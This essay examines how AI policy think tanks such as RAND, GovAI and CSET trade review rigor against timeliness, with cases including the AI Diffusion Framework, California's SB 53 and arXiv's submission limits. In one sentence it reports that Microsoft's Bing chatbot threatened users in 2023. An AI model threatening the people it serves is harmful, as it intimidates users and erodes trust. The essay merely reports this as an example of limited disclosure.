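# Speed and rigor in AI policy research

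## How AI policy research is made and when governments use it

A think tank is an organization outside government that researches policy questions and tries to inform decisions. In AI policy, those questions include which chips a country should let its companies export and how a regulator should judge whether a new model is safe. Officials turn to outsiders partly because they are short of expert staff. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London-based nonprofit, writes in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that expertise inside government bodies is "uncomfortably scarce".

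Research that answers a policy question may still go unused. In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) call it "far from inevitable" that evidence will inform policy. Whether it does depends a good deal on how long the research takes and how long the decision stays open.

### In-house review

At an academic journal, an editor picks researchers to review a manuscript and can refuse to publish it. A think tank publishes its own work, so it relies on in-house review, which means that it chooses the reviewers itself, though they may work elsewhere. RTI Press, the publishing arm of an American research institute, asks for at least two formal reviews by experts from inside and outside the institute, according to its *Information and Instructions for Reviewers*. It asks for one review of a research brief or policy brief.

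Review practice elsewhere is looser. On Think Tanks, a website about the sector, describes ten think tanks in Eastern Europe and the Commonwealth of Independent States. Nine had a review policy, but only four of the nine had written it down, and seven required reviewers to comment in writing. Some think tanks exempt senior staff. Others hold an internal seminar instead, which On Think Tanks considers valuable but less effective. The sample is small and regional, and none of this evidence is specific to AI research, but it does show that "reviewed" can refer to quite different practices.

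An organization that picks its own reviewers can hurry them in a way that an author can't hurry a journal, but it can also pick friendly ones. Publishing what the reviewers thought is a partial remedy, and it tells readers more than a statement that review took place. For example, in December 2025 Luca Righetti of GovAI estimated how much AI might raise the risk of a bioterrorist attack. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) reviewed the report. GovAI reports that their median estimates were similar to Righetti's, though every forecast was highly uncertain.

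### A RAND report from kickoff to publication

RAND, a large American nonprofit that has advised the US military since the 1940s, publishes the rules by which it judges its own work. It first issued them in 1997 and last revised them in 2022. RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* (2022) has six headings:

- Engagement: researchers talk to the people with a stake in the problem, through interviews, focus groups, advisory panels and similar means.
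- Inclusion: they take in the full range of scientific and policy views and weigh them by the evidence.
- Relevance: the work is useful to someone who has to act, which includes being feasible and timely.
- Rigor: the methods suit a well-formulated question, other researchers could replicate the findings, and the recommendations follow from them.
- Transparency: the team reports its funding, assumptions, data, methods and limitations.
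- Legitimacy: the team works ethically, avoids conflicts of interest and stays independent.

RAND lists "timely" under Relevance and requires teams to set out a project's scope and purpose so that the work will be timely. A sound report that arrives after the decision therefore falls short of RAND's standards, as does a prompt report with bad methods. RAND calls its six standards mutually reinforcing and gives no order of priority among them. Most pairs do reinforce each other, but this is little help to a project leader whose reviewer wants another month of analysis when the sponsor has to decide next week.

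RAND applies the standards at project kickoff, in-progress review and review of the finished product. Getting approval and funding before kickoff can be slow. *Work with Us* sets out the calendar for the research center that RAND runs for the US Department of the Air Force. The department asks its staff for topics in January, a steering group of senior officers approves the research plan in June, and projects begin on October 1, eight or nine months after the request for topics. A general or senior civilian official can propose and pay for an extra project at any time, but the center has an annual ceiling on its research, so RAND advises asking early in the fiscal year.

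Not all of RAND's work follows this calendar. Its Army center concentrates on mid- to long-term issues but also offers "short-term assistance on urgent problems", according to RAND's *About Arroyo*. Some of RAND's AI research has no government client. RAND started its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative itself and funds it from operating income and philanthropic gifts. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across a broad range of tasks.

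The team sets its research questions, data sources and methods at kickoff. RAND allows all of these to change later if circumstances change, and the in-progress review is a natural time to check whether they should. This flexibility matters in AI because a new model can make a research question obsolete halfway through the project.

In-house review differs most from a journal's at the draft stage, because the client reads the work before the public does. RAND issued the draft of one Air Force report on April 22, 2021, and both formal peer reviewers and the Air Force's own subject-matter experts reviewed it. The Army has a similar role in the projects it pays for. A senior Army leader sponsors each project, and RAND says the sponsor helps formulate it, provides data, monitors progress and reviews publications.

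RAND keeps a portal where Air Force personnel can read draft reports and interim briefings that it has not released to anyone else. By the time a report is published, the sponsor may therefore have been using its findings for some time. RAND posts its published studies free of charge and discloses who funded them, according to its *Research Integrity*.

RAND's standards attach no number of days to any of these stages.

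### Reports, Expert Insights and commentary

The research report is RAND's most heavily checked format. In a recent AI example, *Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Sectoral Transformation*, Buenaventura, Shenk and colleagues (2025) assess how far AI has spread in health care, finance, energy and transportation. RAND states in an attached notice that all its research reports undergo "rigorous peer review". These reports can be long. The one by Cox, Burnham and colleagues is 82 pages, and the one by Samaras, Oluwatola and colleagues is 214.

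The next format is Expert Insights, a series RAND describes as "perspectives on timely policy issues". One example is *The Potential for Shared Resources...* (Hottes and Levedahl, 2025), written for local officials who want to use AI tools responsibly. Length doesn't reliably show whether a paper belongs to this series. The paper by Pokhriyal, Najera and colleagues is 21 pages, but the one by Calkins, Lee and colleagues is 90, longer than the full research report by Cox and colleagues.

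Review is a better guide, though an unclear one. The notice on Hottes and Levedahl's paper doesn't mention peer review, but the paper may still have been reviewed, because RAND states that all its research publications pass through a "robust and exacting" quality-assurance process. The checking can be light. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume of essays that RAND and a University of Pennsylvania center commissioned from experts, includes the quality-assurance statement at the front. In a footnote to the introduction, however, the editors explain that they formatted the papers, checked the spelling, edited lightly and otherwise presented them "as submitted", so it would be a mistake to cite one of the essays as a RAND finding.

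In exchange, the format can be very fast. On January 13, 2025, the US Commerce Department released its AI Diffusion Framework, a complicated rule on which countries could buy advanced AI chips and how many. RAND published an analysis of it the next day, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (Heim, 2025).

Commentary, the lightest format, is a short piece of expert opinion or analysis that a think tank publishes within days, after light review or none. RAND's *What to Expect from AI in 2026* (2026) is a roughly 900-word interview with William Marcellino, who oversees the AI tools RAND builds for its own researchers. He predicts a "massive cybersecurity incident" within the year and gives a reason, but the piece has no methods for a reviewer to check. RAND's AGI researchers also post on the newsletter platform Substack, as RAND's *Research and Commentary* shows.

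RAND's tools could also speed up the slower formats. They now scan the existing research on a topic and sort the transcripts of 100 or 200 interviews, and Marcellino credits them with "much faster, higher-quality work". Marcellino doesn't say in the interview how much time they save. The tools wouldn't shorten the wait for a sponsor's approval or a reviewer's comments, so a whole project probably speeds up less than the researcher's own work does.

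### What CSET and GovAI publish

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has produced research for decision-makers since 2019, mostly on AI and national security. Its interim executive director, Helen Toner, describes this work as "independent, technically informed, data-driven analysis." One CSET report on software that helps military commanders make decisions reviews proposed uses, offers a simple framework for thinking about what such systems can and cannot do, and recommends precautions commanders could take.

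GovAI has a wider set of readers, including AI companies as well as governments. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists more than 60 research outputs, most of them papers and reports. The rest are nine short analyses, six opinion articles and five pieces of policy advice. At least four of those five were responses to US agencies, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, that had asked for comments or published a draft. GovAI attributes the advice to the individual researchers and takes no position as an organization.

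In 2025 GovAI's research team grew from 11 to 17 people, and the organization listed 28 papers and reports and eight other outputs. Some of its influence came through work outside that list. GovAI lent staff to the British government and the OECD and gave AI companies feedback on their safety policies, and its policy director served as a vice-chair in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Researchers who work with officials while a text is being drafted can answer their questions the same day.

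### Policy windows

In 2014 RAND described three tiers of success for its research: the work addresses an issue near the top of the policy agenda or helps to put it there, the results reach the people who decide, and the findings directly improve a policy. Good methods alone are not enough for any of these, because someone must also be making a decision on the issue.

The political scientist John Kingdon set out the standard version of this idea in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three largely separate streams: problems that officials have noticed, proposals that specialists have worked out, and the politics of the day. Occasionally the three meet and create a policy window, a short period in which a decision on an issue is open and outside advice can change it. On this account, researchers usually need to have a proposal ready before the window opens, because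 there is seldom time to develop one afterwards.

Some policy windows have dates known in advance. Government consultations have deadlines, and legislative committees schedule markups, the sessions at which members amend a bill. International summits are also scheduled, so researchers can time their work to them. GovAI and the UK AI Security Institute held a conference on companies' safety commitments in November 2024, three months before the Paris AI summit. Other windows open without notice, when a company releases a model with unexpected abilities or an AI system causes harm in public. Researchers cannot plan for these windows or know in advance when they will close.

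On February 6, 2025, the White House asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan, the administration's national strategy for AI. It stopped taking comments on March 15 and published the plan on July 23. Officials presumably kept taking advice in the four months between, but from people they already knew.

The AI Diffusion Framework had a longer comment period, from January to mid-May, according to Federal Regulation Digest's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. But a new administration took office a week after the Commerce Department released the rule, and on May 13, just before comments were due to close, the department announced plans to rescind it. A researcher who spent the whole period perfecting a submission would have finished after the government had decided to drop the rule.

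Manusights, a company that sells feedback on manuscripts, reports the publisher's figures for production times at *Research Policy*, a journal on innovation and technology. These figures are second-hand and cover only one journal, so they are an example of academic production times rather than an average for the field.

| Period | Length in days |
|---|---|
| White House comments on the AI Action Plan | 37 |
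| Comments on the AI Diffusion Framework | about 120 |
| *Research Policy*: submission to first decision | 24 |
| *Research Policy*: submission to decision after review | 111 |
| *Research Policy*: submission to acceptance | 469 |
| RAND's Air Force center: call for topics to start of research | about 240 to 270 |
| Heim's Expert Insights paper: release of the rule to publication | 1 |

If an author had submitted a finished paper to *Research Policy* on the day the White House opened its consultation, the journal, taking its listed time, would have accepted it in May 2026, ten months after the plan came out. A project on the Air Force center's regular calendar would not have begun before either window closed. A commentary, a formal comment or a quick Expert Insights paper can be finished in 37 days. A long study can be finished in that time only if work on it began well before anyone knew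 the date.

Most of the thinking behind Heim's one-day analysis was done before the Commerce Department released the rule, so the analysis is less of an exception than it looks. GovAI's output list for the previous year includes papers Heim co-authored on computing power as a tool of AI governance, the role of cloud providers, and what renting chips through the cloud means for export controls.

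## The case for review before publication

Supporters of review point to the damage an error can do. Officials act on what they read, so a mistake in a report can end up in a rule. The mistake also hurts the think tank, which can influence officials only through its reputation. And since anyone can now post an opinion on AI within the hour, an institution with paid staff has to offer something more, which supporters say is mostly checking.

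Helen Toner of CSET made a version of this case in December 2025 in *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. The host, Jordan Schneider, suggested that facts now matter less than ever because shouting matches on social media have become part of the policy debate. Toner replied that the US government has millions of employees, and that the subject experts among them want details and evidence whatever the headlines are about. When the Biden administration was considering controls on American investment abroad, CSET's staff asked officials how they would implement the controls and whether they had the information to do it. Toner argues that accuracy matters because governments that don't know what is going on try things that backfire.

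Schneider also pointed out that one person with AI tools can now produce in two hours a data visualization that he once assumed would take a team and budget like CSET's. Toner responded with an example of work that still takes a team, CSET's use of language models to analyze about 3,000 Chinese military contracts for AI. A larger group can test several models on such a task and validate the results. If a model misread one contract in 20, for example, 150 of the 3,000 would be wrong, and an analyst who looked only at the output couldn't tell.

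Toner runs an organization that promotes its careful data work, so she is hardly a neutral judge of what officials want, and she gives no figures on the demand. The contracts example also involves checking during the research, which makes it a good argument for having colleagues but a weaker one for delaying a finished draft for outside review.

### California after SB 1047

Toner's best evidence that careful work changes policy comes from California, where she sees a "crazy turnaround". In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state sue them if they failed. Toner calls the debate over it "awful". A year later California enacted a different AI safety law, SB 53, with much less of a fight. Between the two bills, a panel of experts wrote a report whose recommendations,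 Toner says, the state adopted.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 29, 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and announces that outside experts will advise the state |
| March 18, 2025 | The panel publishes a draft report and asks for comments |
| June 17, 2025 | The panel publishes the final report |
| July 2025 | Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, adds transparency requirements to SB 53 |
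| September 29, 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |

The panel recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the state collect incident reports and protect whistleblowers, and that outsiders evaluate the models. SB 53 follows much of this. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish whistleblowers. However, the law doesn't require outside audits, and Wiener's bill included whistleblower protections before the panel published its draft.

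The calmer outcome has at least two other explanations. SB 53 requires less of companies than SB 1047 would have. It mostly makes them publish and report information, and many leading developers had already promised to do some of this voluntarily, so they had less reason to object. Wiener might well have written a narrower bill after the veto even without the panel. Newsom had also asked for the experts' advice himself, so vetoing a bill that followed it would have been awkward. The report probably helped by giving both politicians a text to agree on, but the sequence of events can't show how much.

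The panel took almost nine months. It could take that long because the governor who had asked for its advice would also sign or veto the next bill. A think tank whose advice nobody has requested can't expect a legislature to wait.

### What reviewers change in a draft

Little direct evidence exists on how in-house review affects policy papers. Some comes from a RAND defense analyst who also edits freelance for several think tanks and often receives reports that others have already reviewed and marked up. The analyst sees a huge difference in writing quality between papers that had one or two polite reviewers and papers that had three or more experts go through every line.

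This is one person's impression of how well the papers were written. Papers with three expert reviewers probably also had more money and more experienced authors, so the reviews may not be the only reason they were better written. Still, it suggests that requiring a minimum number of reviews guarantees little. For example, one uncritical review would satisfy RTI Press's rule for policy briefs.

Clear writing matters more in a policy paper than it might in a journal article. The same editor tells of a senior researcher who wrote an assessment of US-China military competition for a top Pentagon official. The official found it useful but hard to read. The researcher brought in a graphic designer for a second version, and soon Pentagon and congressional staff were reading and sharing it.

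Reviewers can change less once a draft is finished, because by then the team has usually spent its budget on its method. The editor, who also thinks that think tanks are often too slow to inform urgent decisions, says many researchers ask for comments and then object when the comments are negative or would require a different method. The editor therefore advises asking for feedback throughout the project. RAND's in-progress review provides such feedback, and it may well prevent more errors than the review at the end.

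### Errors that reach policy

The standard example of a flawed study that misled governments is "Growth in a Time of Debt", a 2010 economics paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. It reported that economies grow more slowly once their debts pass certain levels, and governments that wanted to cut spending after the financial crisis cited it. Other researchers later tried to replicate the results and found missing data and calculation errors. When they analyzed the data correctly, they found no common trend across OECD countries, which are mostly rich.

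Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, use this case as a warning for AI policy. They repeat an argument that the eurozone relied on Reinhart and Rogoff's paper to support its rule that a member's debt should not exceed 60% of GDP, and they connect British austerity to hundreds of thousands of excess deaths. This puts too much weight on one paper. The 60% limit goes back to the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, and many of the politicians who cited Reinhart and Rogoff already wanted to cut spending. The error still did harm, because it gave those politicians a respectable source and made the cuts harder to oppose.

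It's also unclear whether ordinary review would have caught the mistakes. The paper appeared in an issue of conference papers that the *American Economic Review* didn't put through its usual peer review. But the mistakes were in the data and calculations, so a reviewer who read only the text, without opening the spreadsheet, would probably have missed them.

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams also make a broader argument about the volume of research. They define a signal-to-noise ratio for research as the number of papers whose findings other teams can reproduce compared with the number whose findings they can't. AI researchers publish fast and have weak standards for reproducibility, so policymakers face a great deal of noise. When officials can't tell which findings are solid, companies that know more than they do can steer regulation. In 2024 researchers published 72% more papers in information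 and computer science than in 2019, compared with increases of 34% in economics and 26% in biomedical and clinical research.

Growth in papers doesn't prove that the ratio is falling, and Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams have no direct measure of how many AI findings fail to reproduce. They count how many papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, mention the code-sharing site GitHub, and they acknowledge that this is an imperfect proxy. Their firmer numbers come from other fields:

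- In psychology, a project finished in 2015 repeated 100 published studies, and only 36% of them replicated.
- In cancer biology, a project finished in 2021 set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. It managed 50, and the effects were on average 85% smaller than in the original papers.

These numbers support the case for review but also weaken it, because the studies had come out in established journals. If peer-reviewed findings fail this often, peer review is a weak guarantee, and a think tank needs to check more than the argument and the prose. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams recommend larger samples, publication of negative results, and preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their predictions and methods before they run an experiment. They concede that preregistration can lengthen projects. As a less demanding check, a think tank could have a colleague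 rerun the analysis from the raw data before publication.

### arXiv's limits on submissions

Much AI research first appears as a preprint, a paper posted publicly before or without peer review. The largest preprint server is arXiv, whose volunteer moderators check that submissions are scholarly and on topic but don't peer-review them. AI tools have made papers much easier to write, and since late 2025 arXiv has repeatedly added restrictions.

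The restriction closest to think tank work came in October 2025. arXiv's computer science section now accepts position papers (roughly, academic opinion pieces) and review articles (summaries of existing research) only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them, according to *Attention Authors* (2025). The technology news site 404 Media quotes arXiv's explanation that it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies". arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of an old rule. Ordinary research papers, including those on the social impacts of technology, are exempt, according to the AI news site The Decoder. So a think tank can still post a study with original findings there, but a journal or conference must first accept a paper that argues for a policy, and in-house review presumably doesn't count.

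In November 2025, SocArXiv, a server for social science papers, stopped accepting most papers about AI, including theories about AI's future, for about three months. The server's director explains that the pause was meant to relieve the moderators and give them time to write a policy on AI (Cohen, 2026).

According to the academic blog Economist Writing Every Day, a May 2026 arXiv policy penalizes every listed author if a paper contains clear evidence that they didn't check what their AI tools wrote, such as references to works that don't exist. A fabricated reference is among the easiest errors to catch, since a reviewer only has to look it up. If one is published, probably nobody checked the other references either. Catching them across all of arXiv is harder, and a critic quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) doubted that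 arXiv could enforce its policy at that scale.

On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited every author to two new submissions a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap. Authors had submitted 20,569 papers in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). A limit per author doesn't address growth in the number of authors, and it applies equally to careful and careless papers.

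Avasthi (2026) objects that rejected papers count toward the cap and that the pace of science now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have. The second complaint is fair, but it also supports review before publication. Authors who skipped their own checks left that work to the moderators, and arXiv eventually slowed everyone down, including careful authors.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

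Demanding good evidence can also be a way to avoid acting. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that the state's approach must be "based on empirical evidence and science". In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote this line as one of several they distrust. They agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that lawmakers who wait for a lot of it will neglect some risks and make the evidence harder to get.

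"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" gives several reasons why the existing evidence about AI's risks is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers study harms that are easy to measure, and technology companies fund or employ many of the researchers. A disaster without precedent also leaves no data until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown safely nine times before it exploded in 1986.

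Industries have also used calls for more research to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by forbidding certain uses. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by making them register models, document risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they consider it a reason to adopt process regulation, because these rules produce the missing evidence. Of the 15 process measures they list, the EU had nine fully in place in February 2025, while the US and the UK had one each, a government AI institute.

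Bommasani and many of his co-authors had faced this criticism. In a 2024 article they wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. In their 2025 paper, Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that tobacco and fossil fuel companies exploited uncertainty, and argue that policymakers should not "remain idle" while evidence is weak. They want governments to encourage testing before a model's release, require companies to disclose their safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. They also suggest if-then protocols, in which people agree in advance how to respond if certain evidence appears. People can agree to such a protocol even if they disagree about whether a danger is five or 50 years away.

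The two groups nearly agree on what to do next. Both want rules that generate information, and SB 53 is largely such a law. California is therefore an awkward example of evidence resolving a policy dispute, because the state could pass the law without settling how dangerous the models were. Their remaining disagreement is mainly about how much of a burden such rules impose. Casper and colleagues call the burden of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the risks, but they don't estimate it. Bommasani and colleagues want disclosure duties kept in proportion.

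In a small example of outside checking, Casper and colleagues also pointed out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had ties to AI companies that the article didn't disclose. The 2025 paper lists company ties for several authors, including positions at Meta, Databricks and Together AI.

A reviewer can judge whether a report describes its evidence accurately, even when that evidence is thin. This is separate from how much proof a legislature should want before it acts, which depends on the harm that could come from acting wrongly or too late. Suppose a think tank recommends that developers register their models because nobody knows how dangerous the models are. A reviewer can check whether the cited incidents happened, whether researchers are this uncertain, and whether registration would produce useful information. The objection from Casper and colleagues applies to review only if the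 reviewer holds the report back until someone has proved the danger.

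## The case for speed

The main argument for speed is that even excellent research can't affect a decision that has already been made. In *Do research findings need to be timely to influence policy making?*, Kellner quotes Christopher Whitty, later England's chief medical officer, who complained in 2015 that academics "publish excellent papers after a policy decision rather than good ones before it".

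Think tanks are often late too. The RAND analyst who edits for other think tanks wrote in October 2025, in a personal capacity, that arriving after the decision is a very common way for policy research to fail. The analyst blames slow publication, sponsors who respond slowly, and the burdens of working with classified information. Team leaders are also often so busy with fundraising and networking that their staff wait for feedback.

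Much of this delay does not make the work more accurate. A draft that sits in a director's inbox for three weeks still has the same errors. A think tank could therefore publish much sooner without dropping any review, and some of the apparent conflict between speed and rigor is a management problem. Speed and rigor do conflict when a reviewer has found something worth fixing and officials will decide before anyone can fix it.

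### One day or one year on the AI Diffusion Framework

Heim's RAND paper on the AI Diffusion Framework, published a day after the rule, shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of speed. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The first could buy advanced chips almost freely, the second faced strict caps, and the third was shut out. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares the tiers to classes of travel. The caps were a substitute for tracking every chip, because with fewer spare chips in the world, fewer could reach China.

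In the opening archived in Longterm Wiki's *RAND Perspectives on AI Safety and Governance*, Heim promises policymakers a summary of the rule, then its rationale and strategic implications. He also explained why he thought China couldn't easily fill the gap that American chips would leave. Readers needed the summary quickly. The rule took effect the day the Commerce Department issued it, and companies had to start complying by May 15, 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). A few requirements had a longer grace period of a year, according to BIS, the department's export control bureau.

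Harithas (2025), writing for CSIS, cited the paper in February, so it was useful to others in the field within weeks. The citation does not show that any official changed a decision because of the paper.

On January 20, six days after the paper came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that made advanced AI look much easier to spread. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes American policy as swinging within a week from extreme confidence to "creeping self-doubt". R1 is a model, not a chip, so it didn't refute what Heim had written about China's ability to replace American chips. But people who read the paper in February had to work out for themselves what R1 meant for the rule.

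If RAND had given Heim a year instead, he could have taken R1 into account, interviewed chip buyers in the capped countries about what they would do, and asked outside specialists to test his view of China's capacity. He still couldn't have measured how the caps worked in practice, because two days before most companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would drop the rule. The study would have come out in January 2026, eight months after that announcement and too late to be useful as advice on the rule.

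It might still have been valuable as advice on chip exports. The May announcement only began the repeal process, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), and the Commerce Department planned to issue a replacement. In March 2026 the department withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). So officials were still working on the question 14 months after Heim's paper.

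| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 13, 2024 | The Carnegie Endowment publishes a paper on AI export strategy |
| January 13, 2025 | Commerce issues the AI Diffusion Framework |
| January 14, 2025 | RAND publishes Heim's analysis |
| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| May 13, 2025 | Commerce announces that it will rescind the rule |
| July 2025 | The Center for a New American Security publishes a longer study |
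| March 13, 2026 | News breaks that Commerce has withdrawn its draft on worldwide permits |

The other two papers in the table show that a researcher can be on time without writing in a day. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) compared three possible American strategies a month before the rule came out, when the rule's subject was already foreseeable. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) published more than 30 pages on American leadership in computing power two months after Commerce gave up on the rule, too late for the comment period but early enough for the debate about what should come next. Governments return to subjects like export controls repeatedly, which the simple case for speed overlooks by treating a decision as a single event. A study that misses its first chance to influence policy may get another, though its authors can't know when.

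Heim has since left RAND, where he led a team working on computing power, and is now an independent researcher. He still regularly advises governments and AI companies, so at least some of the demand is presumably for his knowledge and not for RAND's name.

In *Many AI policy careers won't matter* (2026), the career advice organization 80,000 Hours recommends that newcomers build expertise and connections before a policy window opens, so that officials consult them when it does. This matters most on technical subjects, where few other experts may be involved. The organization also advises newcomers to stay flexible and avoid long prerequisites such as PhDs, especially if they expect the key decisions within a few years.

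These recommendations conflict slightly. Heim's speed depended on years of earlier work, and someone who skips a PhD still has to learn the material somewhere. The advice to skip one makes most sense for people who can learn on the job, and less for those whose intended specialty, such as chip design or virology, is hard to learn in a policy office.

### Does being on time make officials use research?

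Research can't change a decision that has already been made, but that doesn't show that publishing sooner makes officials use more research, which is an empirical question. Kellner reviews several studies and concludes that research must be timely for officials to use it, but that timeliness may not be enough.

Most of this evidence comes from interviews. Geddes and colleagues (2017) interviewed and held a workshop with staff of the British Parliament, including committee clerks and librarians. They found no single way for researchers to gain influence, but the staff clearly wanted researchers who could respond within days or weeks. Meisel and colleagues (2019) interviewed 18 American policymakers about research on the opioid epidemic. One wanted less rigor because rigor takes time, saying "I need to be directionally correct."

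That is a sensible standard when a rough answer leads to the same decision as a precise one. If a treatment program prevents somewhere between 200 and 400 deaths, an official can fund it without knowing the exact figure. In AI policy, people often disagree about the direction of a policy's effect, and a quick estimate that gets the direction wrong is worse than no estimate. Supporters of the chip caps, for example, thought they would keep China behind, while a critic could reply that the caps would send buyers to Chinese suppliers.

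Lammers and colleagues (2024) simulated groups of decision-makers using a Hegselmann–Krause model, in which each simulated person holds an opinion, expressed as a number, and repeatedly moves toward the average of the opinions close to their own. In the standard version, someone at 0.3 who listens to views within 0.2 would take account of a colleague at 0.45 but ignore one at 0.6. Lammers and colleagues varied the group's size, initial opinions and open-mindedness, the urgency of the decision and the uncertainty of the evidence. They ran the model for intelligence analysts looking for terrorist activity and for inspectors checking the safety of chicken meat.

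They had expected that more certain evidence could at least partly make up for arriving late, but in the simulations it couldn't. One likely reason is that people in such a model settle into groups that no longer listen to views far from their own, so there may be nobody close enough for even strong evidence to persuade. Real committees may behave this way too, but a simulation can't establish that. As Kellner points out, this one leaves out differences in power, and a single minister who changes their mind can matter more than the average view of 20 officials.

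The broadest source in Kellner's review is a systematic review by Ouimet and colleagues (2024), which covers 21 studies of research use in legislatures. Six studies found that it helps to have research available when a policy window opens, and one found that it helps if researchers can respond rapidly. Two named poor timing as an obstacle. Eight found that research has to be concise and clear to nonspecialists, and eight found that legislators lack time or must decide quickly. These counts don't measure how much each factor matters, but they give no reason to rank timing above clear writing. In a separate survey of more than 2,000 Australian officials, over half said they didn't have enough time to read the academic literature relevant to their work, so getting a 90-page report a month earlier probably wouldn't help them much.

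None of this settles whether research gets used because it is timely. Officials who ignored a study because they disliked its conclusion may prefer to say that it came too late. Case studies are biased too, because researchers tend to write up the occasions when advice succeeded. Good contacts in government also make think tanks both more punctual, because they hear about decisions early, and more persuasive. A better test would be to send the same short brief to legislators' offices at randomly chosen times before a vote, then compare how many used it. Kellner's review includes no such experiment.

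Faster research may also be wasted if the government is too rushed to use it. Dzimwasha, Davison and Hodgkin (2025), in *Rapid policy making*, studied British civil service work that is urgent but not a response to a real emergency, such as work done because a minister wants something to announce. For the Institute for Government, a London think tank, they surveyed 135 policy officials, conducted 32 interviews with civil servants and research institutes, and ran six workshops. They found that rushed teams sideline data and evidence, analyze superficially and fail to learn from earlier policies. An official who worked on compensation for victims of infected blood called the consultation "pretty meaningless" because the team had no time to engage properly with the responses.

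Dzimwasha and colleagues collected officials' experiences and well-known failures. They didn't compare fast policies with a matched set of slow ones, which can also ignore evidence. Still, researchers can use their finding that officials under pressure narrow their options early and rely on familiar or existing ideas. This tendency favors a think tank whose proposal officials already know over one that starts writing when the minister makes an announcement.

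### Advocates and draft bills

Some people in AI policy think researchers have already produced plenty of good ideas, but the main problem is that too few people are presenting them to anyone who could act on them. In their view, neither speed nor review addresses that problem.

The director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group, made this argument in a series of essays in 2025. The director ranks work by its distance from the goal of changing AI companies' incentives. Passing a law changes those incentives directly. Persuading legislators to pass it is one step away, drafting it is two, commenting on someone else's proposal is three, and general theory is four. Each step depends on the people at the step before it, so support work is useful only when there are many people to support, just as a surveyor is worth having on a building site with 1,000 workers but not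 on one with two.

The director also expresses the value of the field's work as Q × P, the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of its advocacy. If Q is 8 and P is 1, one more unit of quality raises the product from 8 to 9, while one more unit of advocacy raises it to 16.

This argument depends on a real shortage of advocates (people whose main work is persuading decision-makers to adopt a policy). The usual figure, 3.6 researchers per advocate in the United States, comes from the director's own count. The director used organizations' websites and LinkedIn to classify people by job title, split managers and support staff between the two groups, and arrived at 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates.

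The count is a reasonable rough estimate, but it has several weaknesses:

- The director didn't publish the list of names, so outsiders can't easily check it.
- It leaves out CAIP's own 10 staff. Counting them all as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1.
- It leaves out 22 people at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Counting them as researchers would raise the ratio to about 4.0.
- It covers only people who appear to favor some active governance of AI, so it describes one side of the debate and not AI policy as a whole.
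- Many researchers also brief officials. The director allows for this and still gets a ratio of almost 3.

A ratio also can't show what the right balance is. The head of CeSIA, a French think tank, repeats the figure in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) and suggests that the field should have at least as many advocates as researchers, perhaps three times as many. The CeSIA head warns researchers that "most likely, no one will read your 50-page paper," and estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risks from AI.

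CeSIA also searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI. The word "cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. The search matched only exact words, so it missed people who described the same danger differently. A reader found that about 7% of the submissions raised some concern about losing control of AI, which is still a small share but much larger than the counts for "superintelligence" and "takeover" suggest.

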